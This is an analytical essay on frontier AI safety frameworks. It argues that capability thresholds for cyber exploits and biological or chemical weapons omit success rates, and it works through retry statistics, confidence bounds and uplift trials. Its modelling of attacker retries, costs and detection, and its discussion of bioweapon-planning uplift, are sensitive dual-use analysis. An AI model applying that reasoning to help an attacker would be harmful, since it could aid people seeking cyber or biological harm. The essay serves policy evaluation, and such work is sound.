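# Unstated success thresholds in frontier safety frameworks and capability reports

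## What a success rate is and where a capability threshold needs one

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer lists the dangerous abilities it tests for in its most advanced models, and the safeguards it will apply once a model has one of them. The sentence that describes such an ability is a capability threshold. An example comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, equipped with tools, it "can identify and develop functional zero-day exploits" of every severity, in many well-defended systems that matter, with no person helping. (A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. There is also a second route to the level: planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from nothing but a high-level goal.)

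This sentence matters because OpenAI has to halt further development of any model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI first placed a model at that level in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026). Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) covers another, much cheaper model at the same level. In late October, it still used the threshold from the April 2025 version of the framework, although OpenAI had announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework.

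Suppose testers give a model a well-defended program with an undiscovered flaw, and it builds a working exploit in one run out of twenty. One reader will conclude that the model can do it, since it did once and an attacker can run it again, while another will conclude that it can't, since it fails 95% of the time. OpenAI's sentence is compatible with both conclusions because it doesn't specify how often the model must succeed. Deciding between them requires a success rate, meaning the share of attempts at a defined task that succeed under stated conditions, and a rule for how high that share must be.

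Other developers' frameworks resemble OpenAI's in this respect. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds. The threshold wordings METR compares mostly use "can", "provides" and "the ability to".

### Three places for a rate

A developer can state a success rate in the threshold itself. A made-up example is "builds a working exploit for at least half of the programs in a fixed set, within ten attempts at each".

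The scoring rule of a proxy test can also include a success rate. Developers can't test a dangerous ability on a real power grid, for example, so they use measurable tasks that stand in for that ability. The scoring rule specifies whether solving a task means succeeding on the first run, in at least one of ten runs, or in most of the ten.

Finally, the decision rule specifies which scores count as crossing the capability threshold. It can include a cut-off, such as treating the model as over the threshold once it solves 60% of the tasks.

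Scoring rules and decision rules are easy to confuse because both produce percentages. Suppose a system card (the report a developer publishes with a model, including its dangerous-capability results) gives a score of 60%, where a task counts as solved if any of ten runs succeeded. From the score alone, the share of individual runs that succeeded could be anywhere from 6% to 60%.

The three can differ, as they do in OpenAI's framework, whose threshold sentences contain no rate. OpenAI does set numbers in advance for its proxy tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations. These "indicative thresholds" are levels of performance that indicate a model may have reached a capability threshold, though the passage that introduces them gives no figures. Staff then compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can find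 that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside assessment. It uses both the indicative results and what the framework calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations.

So a number exists, but it doesn't determine whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's companion document for regulators, is more explicit about this. It says some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that it has. Medical screening tests work the same way, and the approach is reasonable because a proxy test is often easier than the real task, so a model might do well on the proxy and still fail in the world. However,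 this means the pre-set numbers mostly determine when OpenAI may stop investigating whether a model has reached a threshold, and no published number determines when it has. The same document says its cyber tiers form a system that "seeks to quantify model capabilities" and calls them measurable thresholds, yet none of the three tier descriptions contains a figure.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on testing practice from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint industry body, says that one of the hardest parts of the work is deciding what level of performance meaningfully lowers the barriers to harm. Its main suggestion is to compare performance with that of human experts, at least for ruling risk out. If a novice working with the model performs well below expert level on the key technical tasks, the barrier still stands. That seems sensible, but experts also fail at hard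 laboratory procedures, so "expert level" is itself a success rate that somebody has to measure.

### What a complete claim specifies

A percentage alone isn't enough either, because "the model succeeds 40% of the time" can mean very different things. A claim that two people could check and agree on needs about seven parts.

- The task, and the set of tasks it comes from. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, found that GPT-4o solved 61.2% of tasks in a simulated shop and 35.2% in a simulated airline. Both are correct success rates for the same model.
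- What counts as success. In that test an agent succeeds if the final state of the database is right and its messages to the customer contain the required information. An agent that issued a refund without asking the customer to confirm could still pass, although it broke the shop's rules.
- The number of attempts, and how the score combines them.
- The elicitation effort, meaning the prompting, tools, repeated sampling and extra training that testers spend on drawing out the most a model can do.
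- How much human help the model may have along the way.
- The baseline. If the claim is that a model helps people, the comparison might be with the same people using a search engine, or using the tools of some earlier year, or using nothing.
- The statistical confidence, which depends mostly on how many runs lie behind the number.

OpenAI's Critical sentence covers more of this list than it first appears to. It specifies that the model gets no human help. "Functional" partly defines success, and "many" hardened systems partly defines the task set, though not how many systems or which ones. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it elicits capabilities with the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, which are the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The company treats the result of any single round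 of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model could do outside testing. A baseline matters less for a model acting alone than for one assisting a person. The three numerical items on the list are missing: the number of attempts, the share that must succeed, and the confidence.

Better tools and prompts raise the success rate of the same model on the same task, so a rate reported without its elicitation conditions is almost meaningless. The Frontier Model Forum says that elicitation effort should match what the relevant adversaries could realistically manage, given their resources and alternatives. The number of attempts could be set the same way. It would be odd to apply this standard to prompts and tools but not to retries, since running the model again is the easiest elicitation technique.

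### Repeated attempts

Let $p$ be the probability that a model succeeds at a given task in one attempt. Assume for now that attempts are independent, so failing one does not change the chance of failing the next.

The probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is called pass@k. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

The probability that every one of $k$ attempts succeeds is called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), and it is simply

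$$\text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

The chance of at least one success and the chance of succeeding every time diverge quickly as the number of attempts grows. The model above, with $p$ = 5%, has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50, but only a 0.25% chance of succeeding twice in a row. Even a model with $p$ = 95% has only a 60% chance of getting through 10 attempts without a failure.

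In practice $p$ is unknown and testers have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. The obvious shortcut is to put the measured rate into the formula. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out that this gives a pass@k that is consistently too low. The reason is the shape of the curve: it flattens as $p$ rises, so a measurement that is too high by some amount adds less than one that is too low by the same amount takes away. The remedy is to count instead. If $c$ out of $n$ runs succeeded, one asks how often a random draw of $k$ of those runs would contain a success, which gives

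$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With one success in 20 runs and $k$ = 10, the shortcut gives 40% and the count gives 50%, a difference that matters when a score is near a cut-off. For pass^k the shortcut overestimates instead, and *τ-bench* uses the matching count, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

The independence assumption causes more trouble than the choice of estimator. The formulas hold for one task with one $p$, but a benchmark score is an average over many tasks. An average of 5% might mean that the model has a 5% chance at every task, or that it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest. Fifty attempts at each task would raise the score to 92% in the first case and leave it at 5% in the second.

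Real results lie between these extremes. *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out multi-step jobs in software products, ran each task three times. Its top model, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 73.79% of attempts on average. It succeeded at least once on 87.62% of tasks (pass@3) and all three times on 58.82% (pass^3). If every task had been equally hard for it, $1-(1-p)^3$ and $p^3$ would predict about 98% and 40%. Retries helped less than predicted, and the model was more consistent, because it reliably succeeded at some tasks and reliably failed at others. Applying $1-(1-p)^k$ to an average score from a system card will therefore probably overstate what an attacker gains from retrying.

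*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a related example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One imaginary model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. Another solves nine tasks at least once but none on all four attempts. Both could have the same pass rate, with 24 successes in 40 attempts. For a dangerous capability, the second model is arguably more worrying, at least if the attacker can retry, because it can solve more of the tasks.

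### Chains of steps

Many of the threats that thresholds describe are sequences of steps. For example, an intruder must get into a network, gain higher privileges, move to another machine, and so on. If a chain has $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$, and there is no way to recover from a failed step, the chain succeeds with probability $p^n$, which is the pass^k formula with steps in place of attempts.

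Small differences in the success rate per step become large over a long chain. A model that completes each step 98% of the time completes a 32-step chain 52% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the chain 19% of the time, and at 90% only 3%. So a model can look highly capable when testers examine each component separately and still rarely complete the full attack. An improvement from 90% to 98% per step looks modest on a component test but makes completing the full attack about fifteen times as likely.

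The 32-step chain's 3% success rate assumes that the model has no way to recover from a failed step. If the model can notice a failure and retry the step once, a step with a 90% success rate succeeds 99% of the time, and the chain succeeds 72% of the time. That is a larger gain than raising the per-step success rate from 90% to 98% without retries. A test that stops the model at its first error can therefore badly understate what the model would do in an attack where it could recover from errors.

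### Zero successes

A model that fails every test run may still be able to do the task. Testers often report a result like "0 out of 20", but a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 20 runs 36% of the time. The usual 95% upper bound is the highest success rate at which 20 failures in a row would still have a 5% chance of happening. Solving $(1-p)^{20} = 0.05$ gives $p$ of about 14%, so zero successes in 20 runs is compatible with a model that succeeds about once in every seven tries. An attacker who ran such a model ten times would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

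Ruling out low success rates takes many runs. To bring the 95% upper confidence bound down to 5%, testers need 59 straight failures, and to bring it down to 1% they need 299. (When every run fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.) That many runs may be feasible for an automated coding task, but not for a laboratory study in which each attempt takes a person weeks.

The bound also accounts only for chance. It is valid only if testers elicited the model as well as an attacker would and used the right tasks. The Frontier Model Forum advises caution with negative results from simulated attacks because the design may have been limited, or because a larger sample might have revealed an ability hidden by noise. It says assessment reports "may" include error margins and confidence intervals.

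### Which rate matters for which threat

Whether pass@k or pass^k is the better measure depends on the task. *τ-bench* gives the rule of thumb that pass@k suits finding solutions that can be checked well, such as code that has to pass automated tests, while pass^k suits work that has to go right every time, such as customer service. For dangerous tasks, the choice similarly depends on the consequences of a failure for the attacker.

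A low success rate is enough for an attacker looking for an exploit in a program that they can run on their own machine. A failed attempt uses some computing time, but nobody sees it, and the attacker can usually tell whether an exploit works by running it. At a success rate of $p$, the attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average to get a success. If each attempt costs \$50, a working exploit costs \$1,000 on average at a 5% success rate and \$5,000 at a 1% rate.

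Retries don't help someone who can't tell which attempt succeeded. If a model gives them ten candidate recipes and they can act on only one, their chance of success is $p$, the same as if they had asked once. A novice at a laboratory bench is in this position, because they might learn only weeks later that a step went wrong, and might never learn which one. Thresholds about helping novices therefore seem to need a much higher success rate than thresholds about finding software flaws, though a model that is good at troubleshooting can provide part of the missing check.

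Detection changes things again. Suppose each failed attempt against a live, monitored network has a probability $d$ of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. Each attempt ends in success, in a failure that ends the campaign, or in a failure that nobody notices, after which the attacker tries again. The chance of eventually succeeding is then

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}.$$

With $p$ = 5% per attempt and no detection, a patient attacker eventually succeeds. If each failure has a 10% chance of raising the alarm, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being detected falls to 34%. If each failure has a 50% chance, it falls to just under 10%, though a model with $p$ = 50% would still have a 67% chance against the same defence. This calculation is simplified, since real defenders respond gradually and real attackers can start over somewhere else, but it shows why nobody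 can name a dangerous success rate without also describing the defender.

A single attack can require different success rates at different stages. An intruder may develop an exploit offline, where one success in a hundred attempts is enough, and then use it inside a monitored network, where it has to work more or less the first time. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers models that can develop exploits or carry out attacks from end to end. If the company attached success rates to this threshold, it would probably want a different one for each ability.

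### Four readings of "can"

In ordinary English, "can" has at least four meanings, which differ in the success rate they require. A darts player who has hit the bullseye once can hit it in one sense, but a professional can hit it in a stricter sense.

| Reading of "can" | Success rate per attempt that it implies | Can a model with a 5% rate do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Has done it once | Anything above zero | Yes |
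| Does it within a realistic number of attempts | 6.7% for an even chance in 10 attempts; 0.7% for an even chance in 100 | Depends on the attempts: it reaches an even chance at 14 |
| Usually does it | Above 50% | No |
| Does it dependably | About 99% for a 90% chance of ten successes in a row | No |

"Has done it once" is a poor basis for a policy, even though it needs no further definition, because the verdict depends on how many times the testers try. A developer that tests less would cross fewer thresholds. For example, a model with a success rate of one in a thousand has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts, and a 2% chance in twenty.

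"Within a realistic number of attempts" fixes this by basing the number on the attacker rather than the tester. It also seems closest to what OpenAI intends, since OpenAI says its evaluations should approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. By that standard, a success still counts if the adversary has to run the model fifty times to get it. But the framework doesn't name a number of attempts, so this reading is an inference from the passage on elicitation, not a rule anyone could apply.

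Machine-learning researchers who need a working definition of capability for their experiments have chosen different success rates as the cut-off. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the chance of success in a single attempt, from capability, and counts a question as within a model's reach if its success rate exceeds a small cut-off, typically between 0.1% and 1%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) divides tasks into those a model effectively cannot do, those it can solve reliably within a finite computing budget, and an unstable region in between. It sets the upper limit for "effectively cannot" at about 2.3%, which is also roughly the upper bound on the success rate after 128 straight failures. A model that succeeds at a task 1.5% of the time is therefore capable of it by the first paper's definition but not by the second's. Both papers are about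 reasoning problems, where the cut-off is a technical convenience, but in a safety framework the same gap could decide whether development continues.

Most people who hear that a system can do a job would assume that it usually succeeds, and they would naturally read an average benchmark score above one half the same way. Usual success suits few threats as a threshold for danger. It is far too strict where an attacker can retry without consequence, and too lax where one failure ends the attempt.

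Some drafters add a word to signal that "can" means "can dependably". In Meta's framework, one scenario has small groups of low or moderate skill who "can consistently execute" complex biological laboratory protocols, while most of the other biological thresholds in the texts that METR collected have only "can" or "ability". OpenAI's document for regulators uses both wordings. A model at the lowest tier for loss of control can "reliably" complete complex multi-step tasks, while the top cyber tier has only "can". The drafters may have meant to require more in one place than in the other, but there's no way to know without numbers, and "reliably" might mean 80% to one assessor and 99% to another. Engineers in older fields would specify a number. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the US aviation regulator works to a target of one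 catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

In the same study, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on two benchmarks and measured reliability separately from accuracy, partly by checking how often a model got the same result when it repeated a task. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably but reliability improved only a little. The benchmarks covered everyday agent tasks, not attacks, so the pattern may not hold for dangerous tasks. If it does, successive models would succeed "within a realistic number of attempts" well before they succeeded "dependably", and a developer that had never chosen between the two standards could not say definitively when its threshold was crossed.

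## Biological and chemical weapons: "meaningful" assistance and "significantly help"

Most thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are about a person using a model, so they compare that person's success rates with and without it. A policy then has to specify how big the difference must be. OpenAI describes the difference with the single word "meaningful", and Anthropic with "significantly".

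### Two thresholds for novices

In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI can't release such a model without safeguards against misuse. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

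Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, covered any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, without this condition. Both versions use the words "significantly help".

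Both companies describe the actor well enough that two testers would probably recruit similar people, but they differ in what the actor has to achieve. OpenAI's threshold requires assistance that enables novices to create a threat, so at least some novices must be able to finish. Anthropic's requires only that the model significantly help, which it could do even if the person still fails. Anthropic's task is longer, though, because it includes deployment, while OpenAI's ends with creation.

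Neither company specifies how many novices must succeed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 text, objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100%. If ten novices a year tried to make a weapon, a 0.01% success rate would mean about one success every thousand years, and a 100% rate would mean ten every year.

OpenAI's framework contains a hint in its description of the risk associated with the High threshold, which is a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of biological or chemical terror events. The frequency of such events is the number of people who try multiplied by their success rate, so on this reading a low rate is enough if the harm per event is large. OpenAI counts the death or grave injury of thousands of people as severe harm. With ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, a rise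 of one percentage point in the success rate adds 100 expected deaths a year. Most people would call that meaningful, but they would probably not say that a model "enables" novices to do something at which 99% of them still fail.

The baselines also differ. In its 2025 system cards, Anthropic measured success relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. GPT-4 came out in March of that year, so Anthropic's baseline, unlike OpenAI's, arguably includes a capable chatbot. The same model would therefore show more uplift by OpenAI's standard than by Anthropic's, even if both ran the same test.

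Fixing a baseline year is sensible because a baseline that moved forward with each release could hide a large change. If each of four successive models made novices 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did, no single increase would look alarming, but novices using the fourth model would be about five times as likely to succeed as they were before the first.

### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

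Uplift is the improvement in a person's results with the model over the same person's results with a stated baseline. Let $p_0$ be the success rate with the baseline tools and $p_1$ the success rate with the model. There are two common ways to express the improvement:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \text{difference} = p_1 - p_0.$$

The ratio between two success rates and the absolute difference between them can give different impressions of the same model. If 1,000 people attempt a task and a model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the expected number of successes rises from one to five. If a second model raises the rate from 10% to 50%, the expected number rises from 100 to 500. Both models multiply the success rate by five, but the first adds four expected successes and the second adds 400. If every success did the same damage, the second model would add a hundred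 times as much expected harm.

More generally, if there are $A$ attempts and each success causes harm $H$, a model adds $A \times (p_1 - p_0) \times H$ in expected harm. The added harm therefore depends on the difference between the two success rates, and their ratio isn't enough to calculate it without the baseline rate $p_0$.

The one advantage of ratios is that an analyst can use them without estimating $p_0$. Nobody knows $p_0$ for building a biological weapon, but there is a thin historical record of attacks. If novices currently carry out a serious attack about once in fifty years, a fivefold uplift means one every ten years. This works only if the number of attempts stays the same, and a helpful model might well lead more people to try.

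The uplift ratio also can't exceed $1/p_0$, because no success rate can exceed 100%. The limit is a thousandfold with a baseline of 0.1% and fourfold with a baseline of 25%. This limit matters for the only numerical cut-offs that Anthropic has published for this kind of uplift in its 2025 cards.

### Anthropic's weapons-planning trials

*Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compares seven developers and lists Anthropic as the only one with a human uplift trial. In Anthropic's trials, participants spend up to two days drafting a written plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group has basic internet access, and the other group also has Claude with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte mark the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic says it chose the internet as the comparison because it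 is the most accessible alternative.

Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported cut-offs for both trial marks and uplift. Before the trial, Anthropic had registered an average mark of 80% in the group with Claude as a sign that the model had reached the novice threshold. It took marks below 50% to mean that several key steps were wrong. A separate threat analysis suggested that uplift of at least 5 times in a real-world trial would bring significant additional risk, while uplift of at most 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 used the same two ratios.

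| Model | Average mark without the model | Average mark with it | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (outside participants) | 24% | 50% | about 2.1 | 26 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic staff) | 27% | 57% | about 2.1 | 30 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.70 | 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | 38 points |

The cards give the results of the threat analysis but not the calculation that produced 2.8 and 5. Anthropic says only that its best estimates of real-world uplift rely on a probabilistic model, and that it keeps some of its thresholds and results in this area confidential because they are sensitive. Outsiders can't check the analysis's assumptions, such as the number of attempts per year or the baseline success rate.

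These percentages are scores for plans, not success rates in the previous section's sense. One Anthropic employee using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91%, but the company found that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have led to failure. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial also made at least one critical error. Measured by workable plans, the success rate was therefore zero both with and without the model, so the difference is zero and the ratio is undefined. With only 8 to 10 people in a group, zero successes are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26% to 31%.

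Anthropic calls it conservative to apply cut-offs meant for real-world trials to a written exercise, because planning on paper leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. A model might therefore help much more with writing a plan than with carrying it out. This seems right, but the marking makes the cut-offs harder to reach. The rubric gives credit for partial work, so the control group in the Opus 4 trial averaged 25% without producing a single workable plan. Even perfect marks for everyone who used Claude would have been an uplift of only 4 times, so no model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5 times.

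The Opus 4 card gives "raw uplift" of at least 0.8 as an alternative to the fivefold ratio. If raw uplift means the difference between the two groups' averages, this threshold was also impossible to reach, because a rise from 25% to 100% is only 0.75. If it means the average mark of the group with Claude, as in the earlier card, the threshold corresponds to a ratio of 3.2, which a model could have reached.

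Partial credit compresses the ratio in another way. Suppose, for illustration, that 25% and 63% were the chances of getting each of five necessary steps right. The chance of getting all five right would then rise about 100-fold, from 0.1% to about 10%, while the average marks rise only 2.5-fold. Real plans don't divide up so neatly, and people can fix some mistakes, but the example shows why a ratio of marks below 2.8 can't establish that the ratio of success rates is also below 2.8.

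The measured uplift ratio also changed for reasons unrelated to the model. When Deloitte updated its rubric, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. That drop is about twice the gap between Opus 4's 2.53 and the 2.8 cut-off.

Even taking the marks at face value, the trial was too imprecise to show whether the ratio for Opus 4 was above or below 2.8. The card gives the two averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If the ± is the spread between individual participants and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If the ± is a standard error or a confidence interval, the range is even wider.

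### A laboratory trial with a real success rate

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, measured something closer to the success rate in the threshold. It included 153 novices working in a laboratory, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the model group (5.2%) completed a core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

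On its face, this is evidence that the models didn't help. Its strength depends on how large an effect the trial could have detected. With groups of this size and a baseline of 6.6%, the true rate in the model group would have to be at least about 22%, more than three times the baseline, for the trial to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

Anthropic's two cut-offs lie on either side of that figure. The trial would almost certainly have detected a fivefold increase in the completion rate, to 33%. It would have had roughly a 60% chance of detecting a 2.8-fold increase, to about 18%, and about a 9% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase. A trial designed to detect an effect as small as 1.4-fold would need some 1,600 people in each group.

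A post-hoc estimate in the same study put the models' effect at about 1.4 times per task, with a range from 0.74 (a modest handicap) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). If gains multiplied across tasks, 1.4 times per task would become 2.7 times over three tasks and 5.4 times over five. The completion rates show no sign of this compounding, but nine completions in total are too few to rule it out.

The trial does put a limit on how large the effect is likely to be. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates, calculated from the counts, runs from 0.2 to 2.8. A fivefold uplift therefore looks unlikely for these models, tasks and people, and a 2.8-fold uplift is at the edge of what the data allow. The study does not show that the models gave no uplift, but its small size is not a reason to ignore it.

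Claude roughly doubled people's scores in the planning trials, but in the laboratory study the models made no detectable difference to who finished. One possible explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Experts consulted by Anthropic generally agreed that tacit knowledge matters, though some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated. Differences between the models and tasks in the two studies could also explain the results.

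### How the 2025 verdicts came about

Anthropic had to decide about its 2025 models without any laboratory result of this kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed an uplift of about 2.1 times. Anthropic concluded that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the novice threshold, but warned of a substantial probability that the next model would need stronger safeguards.

The next model, Claude Opus 4, had an uplift of 2.53 times. This was also below the published cut-off of 2.8, so the risk should have counted as acceptable. But Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close" that it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold. In May 2025 it released the model under its ASL-3 Standard, a set of protections against misuse and against theft of the model by non-state attackers. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company calling this step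 "precautionary and provisional".

The decision makes sense under the policy then in force. Anthropic had committed to treating a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it, but the policy didn't specify how far was sufficient. A measured uplift of 2.1 was low enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 2.53 was too high for Opus 4, so the effective cut-off was somewhere in between, and nobody had published it. Erring on the side of caution looks right given how imprecise the trial was, although the decision didn't follow from the published number.

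Besides the trial, the same card reports several other proxy tests for the novice threshold, and their cut-offs imply very different standards of success.

| Proxy test | Cut-off | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% on one, taking the best of five attempts; 72% (pass@5) on the other |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the average score of human experts | Above it, like the model before |
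| Questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 (52%) |
| Evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders | Full success for at least one of ten agents | None |
| General laboratory-skills questions | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three |

A model could reach the fourth cut-off by succeeding once, while the third requires success on more than four questions in five. On the second test, "expert level" meant a score of only 22.1%, because the experts found the questions so hard. Anthropic says that evaluations meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold usually require "consistent, reliable performance", but the test with ten agents didn't require it.

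The cut-offs didn't determine Anthropic's conclusions either. Opus 4 scored above 80% on one of the virology tasks, which under the stated rule should have counted as evidence that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic wrote that the result increased its level of concern. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the same tasks. Both scores were above the 50% cut-off, so these tests could not rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic still concluded from the evidence as a whole that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, and gave it the lighter set of protections. The model's uplift of 1.70 times in the planning trial supported that conclusion, as did expert testers' finding that it was similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

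The card explains its choice of success rate in one place. Anthropic used a set of questions about unusual biology as weak evidence on a higher threshold, which covers state programmes. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 per question, or 0.81 counting the best of 30 attempts. Anthropic preferred the average because an adversary couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right, which is the previous section's argument about retries that nobody can check. A novice might have the same difficulty with the virology tasks, so it isn't obvious why those should count the best of five.

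Most of this evidence concerns biology, although the thresholds also cover chemical weapons. At the time, Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on risk analysis by UK and US government institutes. OpenAI uses its biological tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

In July 2025, OpenAI made a decision much like Anthropic's. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies had applied stronger safeguards to a model without finding that it had crossed the novice threshold, so neither had needed to decide how much help is "meaningful" or "significant".

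### Thresholds for experts

A model reaches OpenAI's second, higher level, Critical, if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as one comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. As in cybersecurity, the consequence is a halt to further development.

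The first route specifies who the model helps but not by how much, even with a vague word like "meaningful". Read literally, it is met if one expert succeeds once. It also gives no baseline, though OpenAI says elsewhere in the framework that it tracks only risks that people couldn't bring about with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. The second route concerns the model alone, so it needs no human baseline, but it does need a success rate, for the same reason as the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

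Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is more specific than the others. It applies to AI systems that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic explains that such a system would let a well-resourced team design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

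Footnotes define most of the terms. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from the best programmes. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The small number of specialists might be in the hundreds, and the weapons of particular concern are those that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19.

Anthropic's policy again omits the success rate, but its wording implies a way to measure it. To substitute for a specialist, the model has to make the team about as likely to succeed as the specialist would. Suppose a team succeeds 1% of the time on its own, 5% of the time with the model and 20% of the time with a specialist. The model gives the team a fivefold uplift but is still far from being a substitute. Most people would accept it as a substitute if the team succeeded 18% of the time with it, but they might disagree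 at 12%. Drug trials that compare a new treatment with an established one face the same problem, and researchers deal with it by fixing in advance how much worse the new treatment may be. Anthropic's policy sets no such margin, and there is no measured success rate for teams with a specialist to use as a baseline.

In the 2025 version, Anthropic based the higher threshold on whether a model could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes, and gave "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one way of doing so. Under the current wording, speeding up a competent team no longer counts unless the model also supplies expertise the team would otherwise have to recruit. The actors are different too, so it is hard to say whether the new threshold is higher overall, but a model that gives large uplift without supplying that expertise is much less likely to cross it than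 the old one.

Anthropic found such a model in June 2026. Its system cards from that year call the threshold for non-novel weapons CB-1 and the one for novel weapons CB-2, and report that the first has been reached but the second has not. According to the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5 without safeguards gives significant uplift to well-resourced threat actors, but Anthropic judged that it had not crossed CB-2. These findings are consistent because uplift differs from substitution, as the example of the 5% and the 20% shows. The size of the gap between them depends on a success rate that the policy doesn't state.

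The current wording of CB-2 took effect on May 26, two weeks before that card. Anthropic (2026) explains in one line that the revision makes the threshold "better track the threat model of concern". That may well be the whole reason, and naming the specialists and the team does make the threat clearer. However, neither the old text nor the new one gives a success rate, so an outsider cannot work out how far the threshold moved, or whether Mythos 5 would have been over it in April.

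The more severe threat also has the higher bar. By the expected-harm formula, if a novel pathogen might kill a million people and a known one a thousand, a success rate a thousand times lower is equally worrying for the novel one, other things being equal. This suggests that the threshold for novel weapons should require less success, but Anthropic's requires the model to match a world-leading specialist. The best defence is that other things aren't equal, because very few well-funded teams want such a weapon and stopping the ones that do is much more expensive than stopping a novice. These are good reasons for a different response, but they concern the number of attempts and the cost of safeguards, which a policy could state separately from the success rate.

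Anthropic's current policy does not mention the ratios of 2.8 and 5. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Passing a threshold also has less drastic consequences than at OpenAI. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and to work with policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

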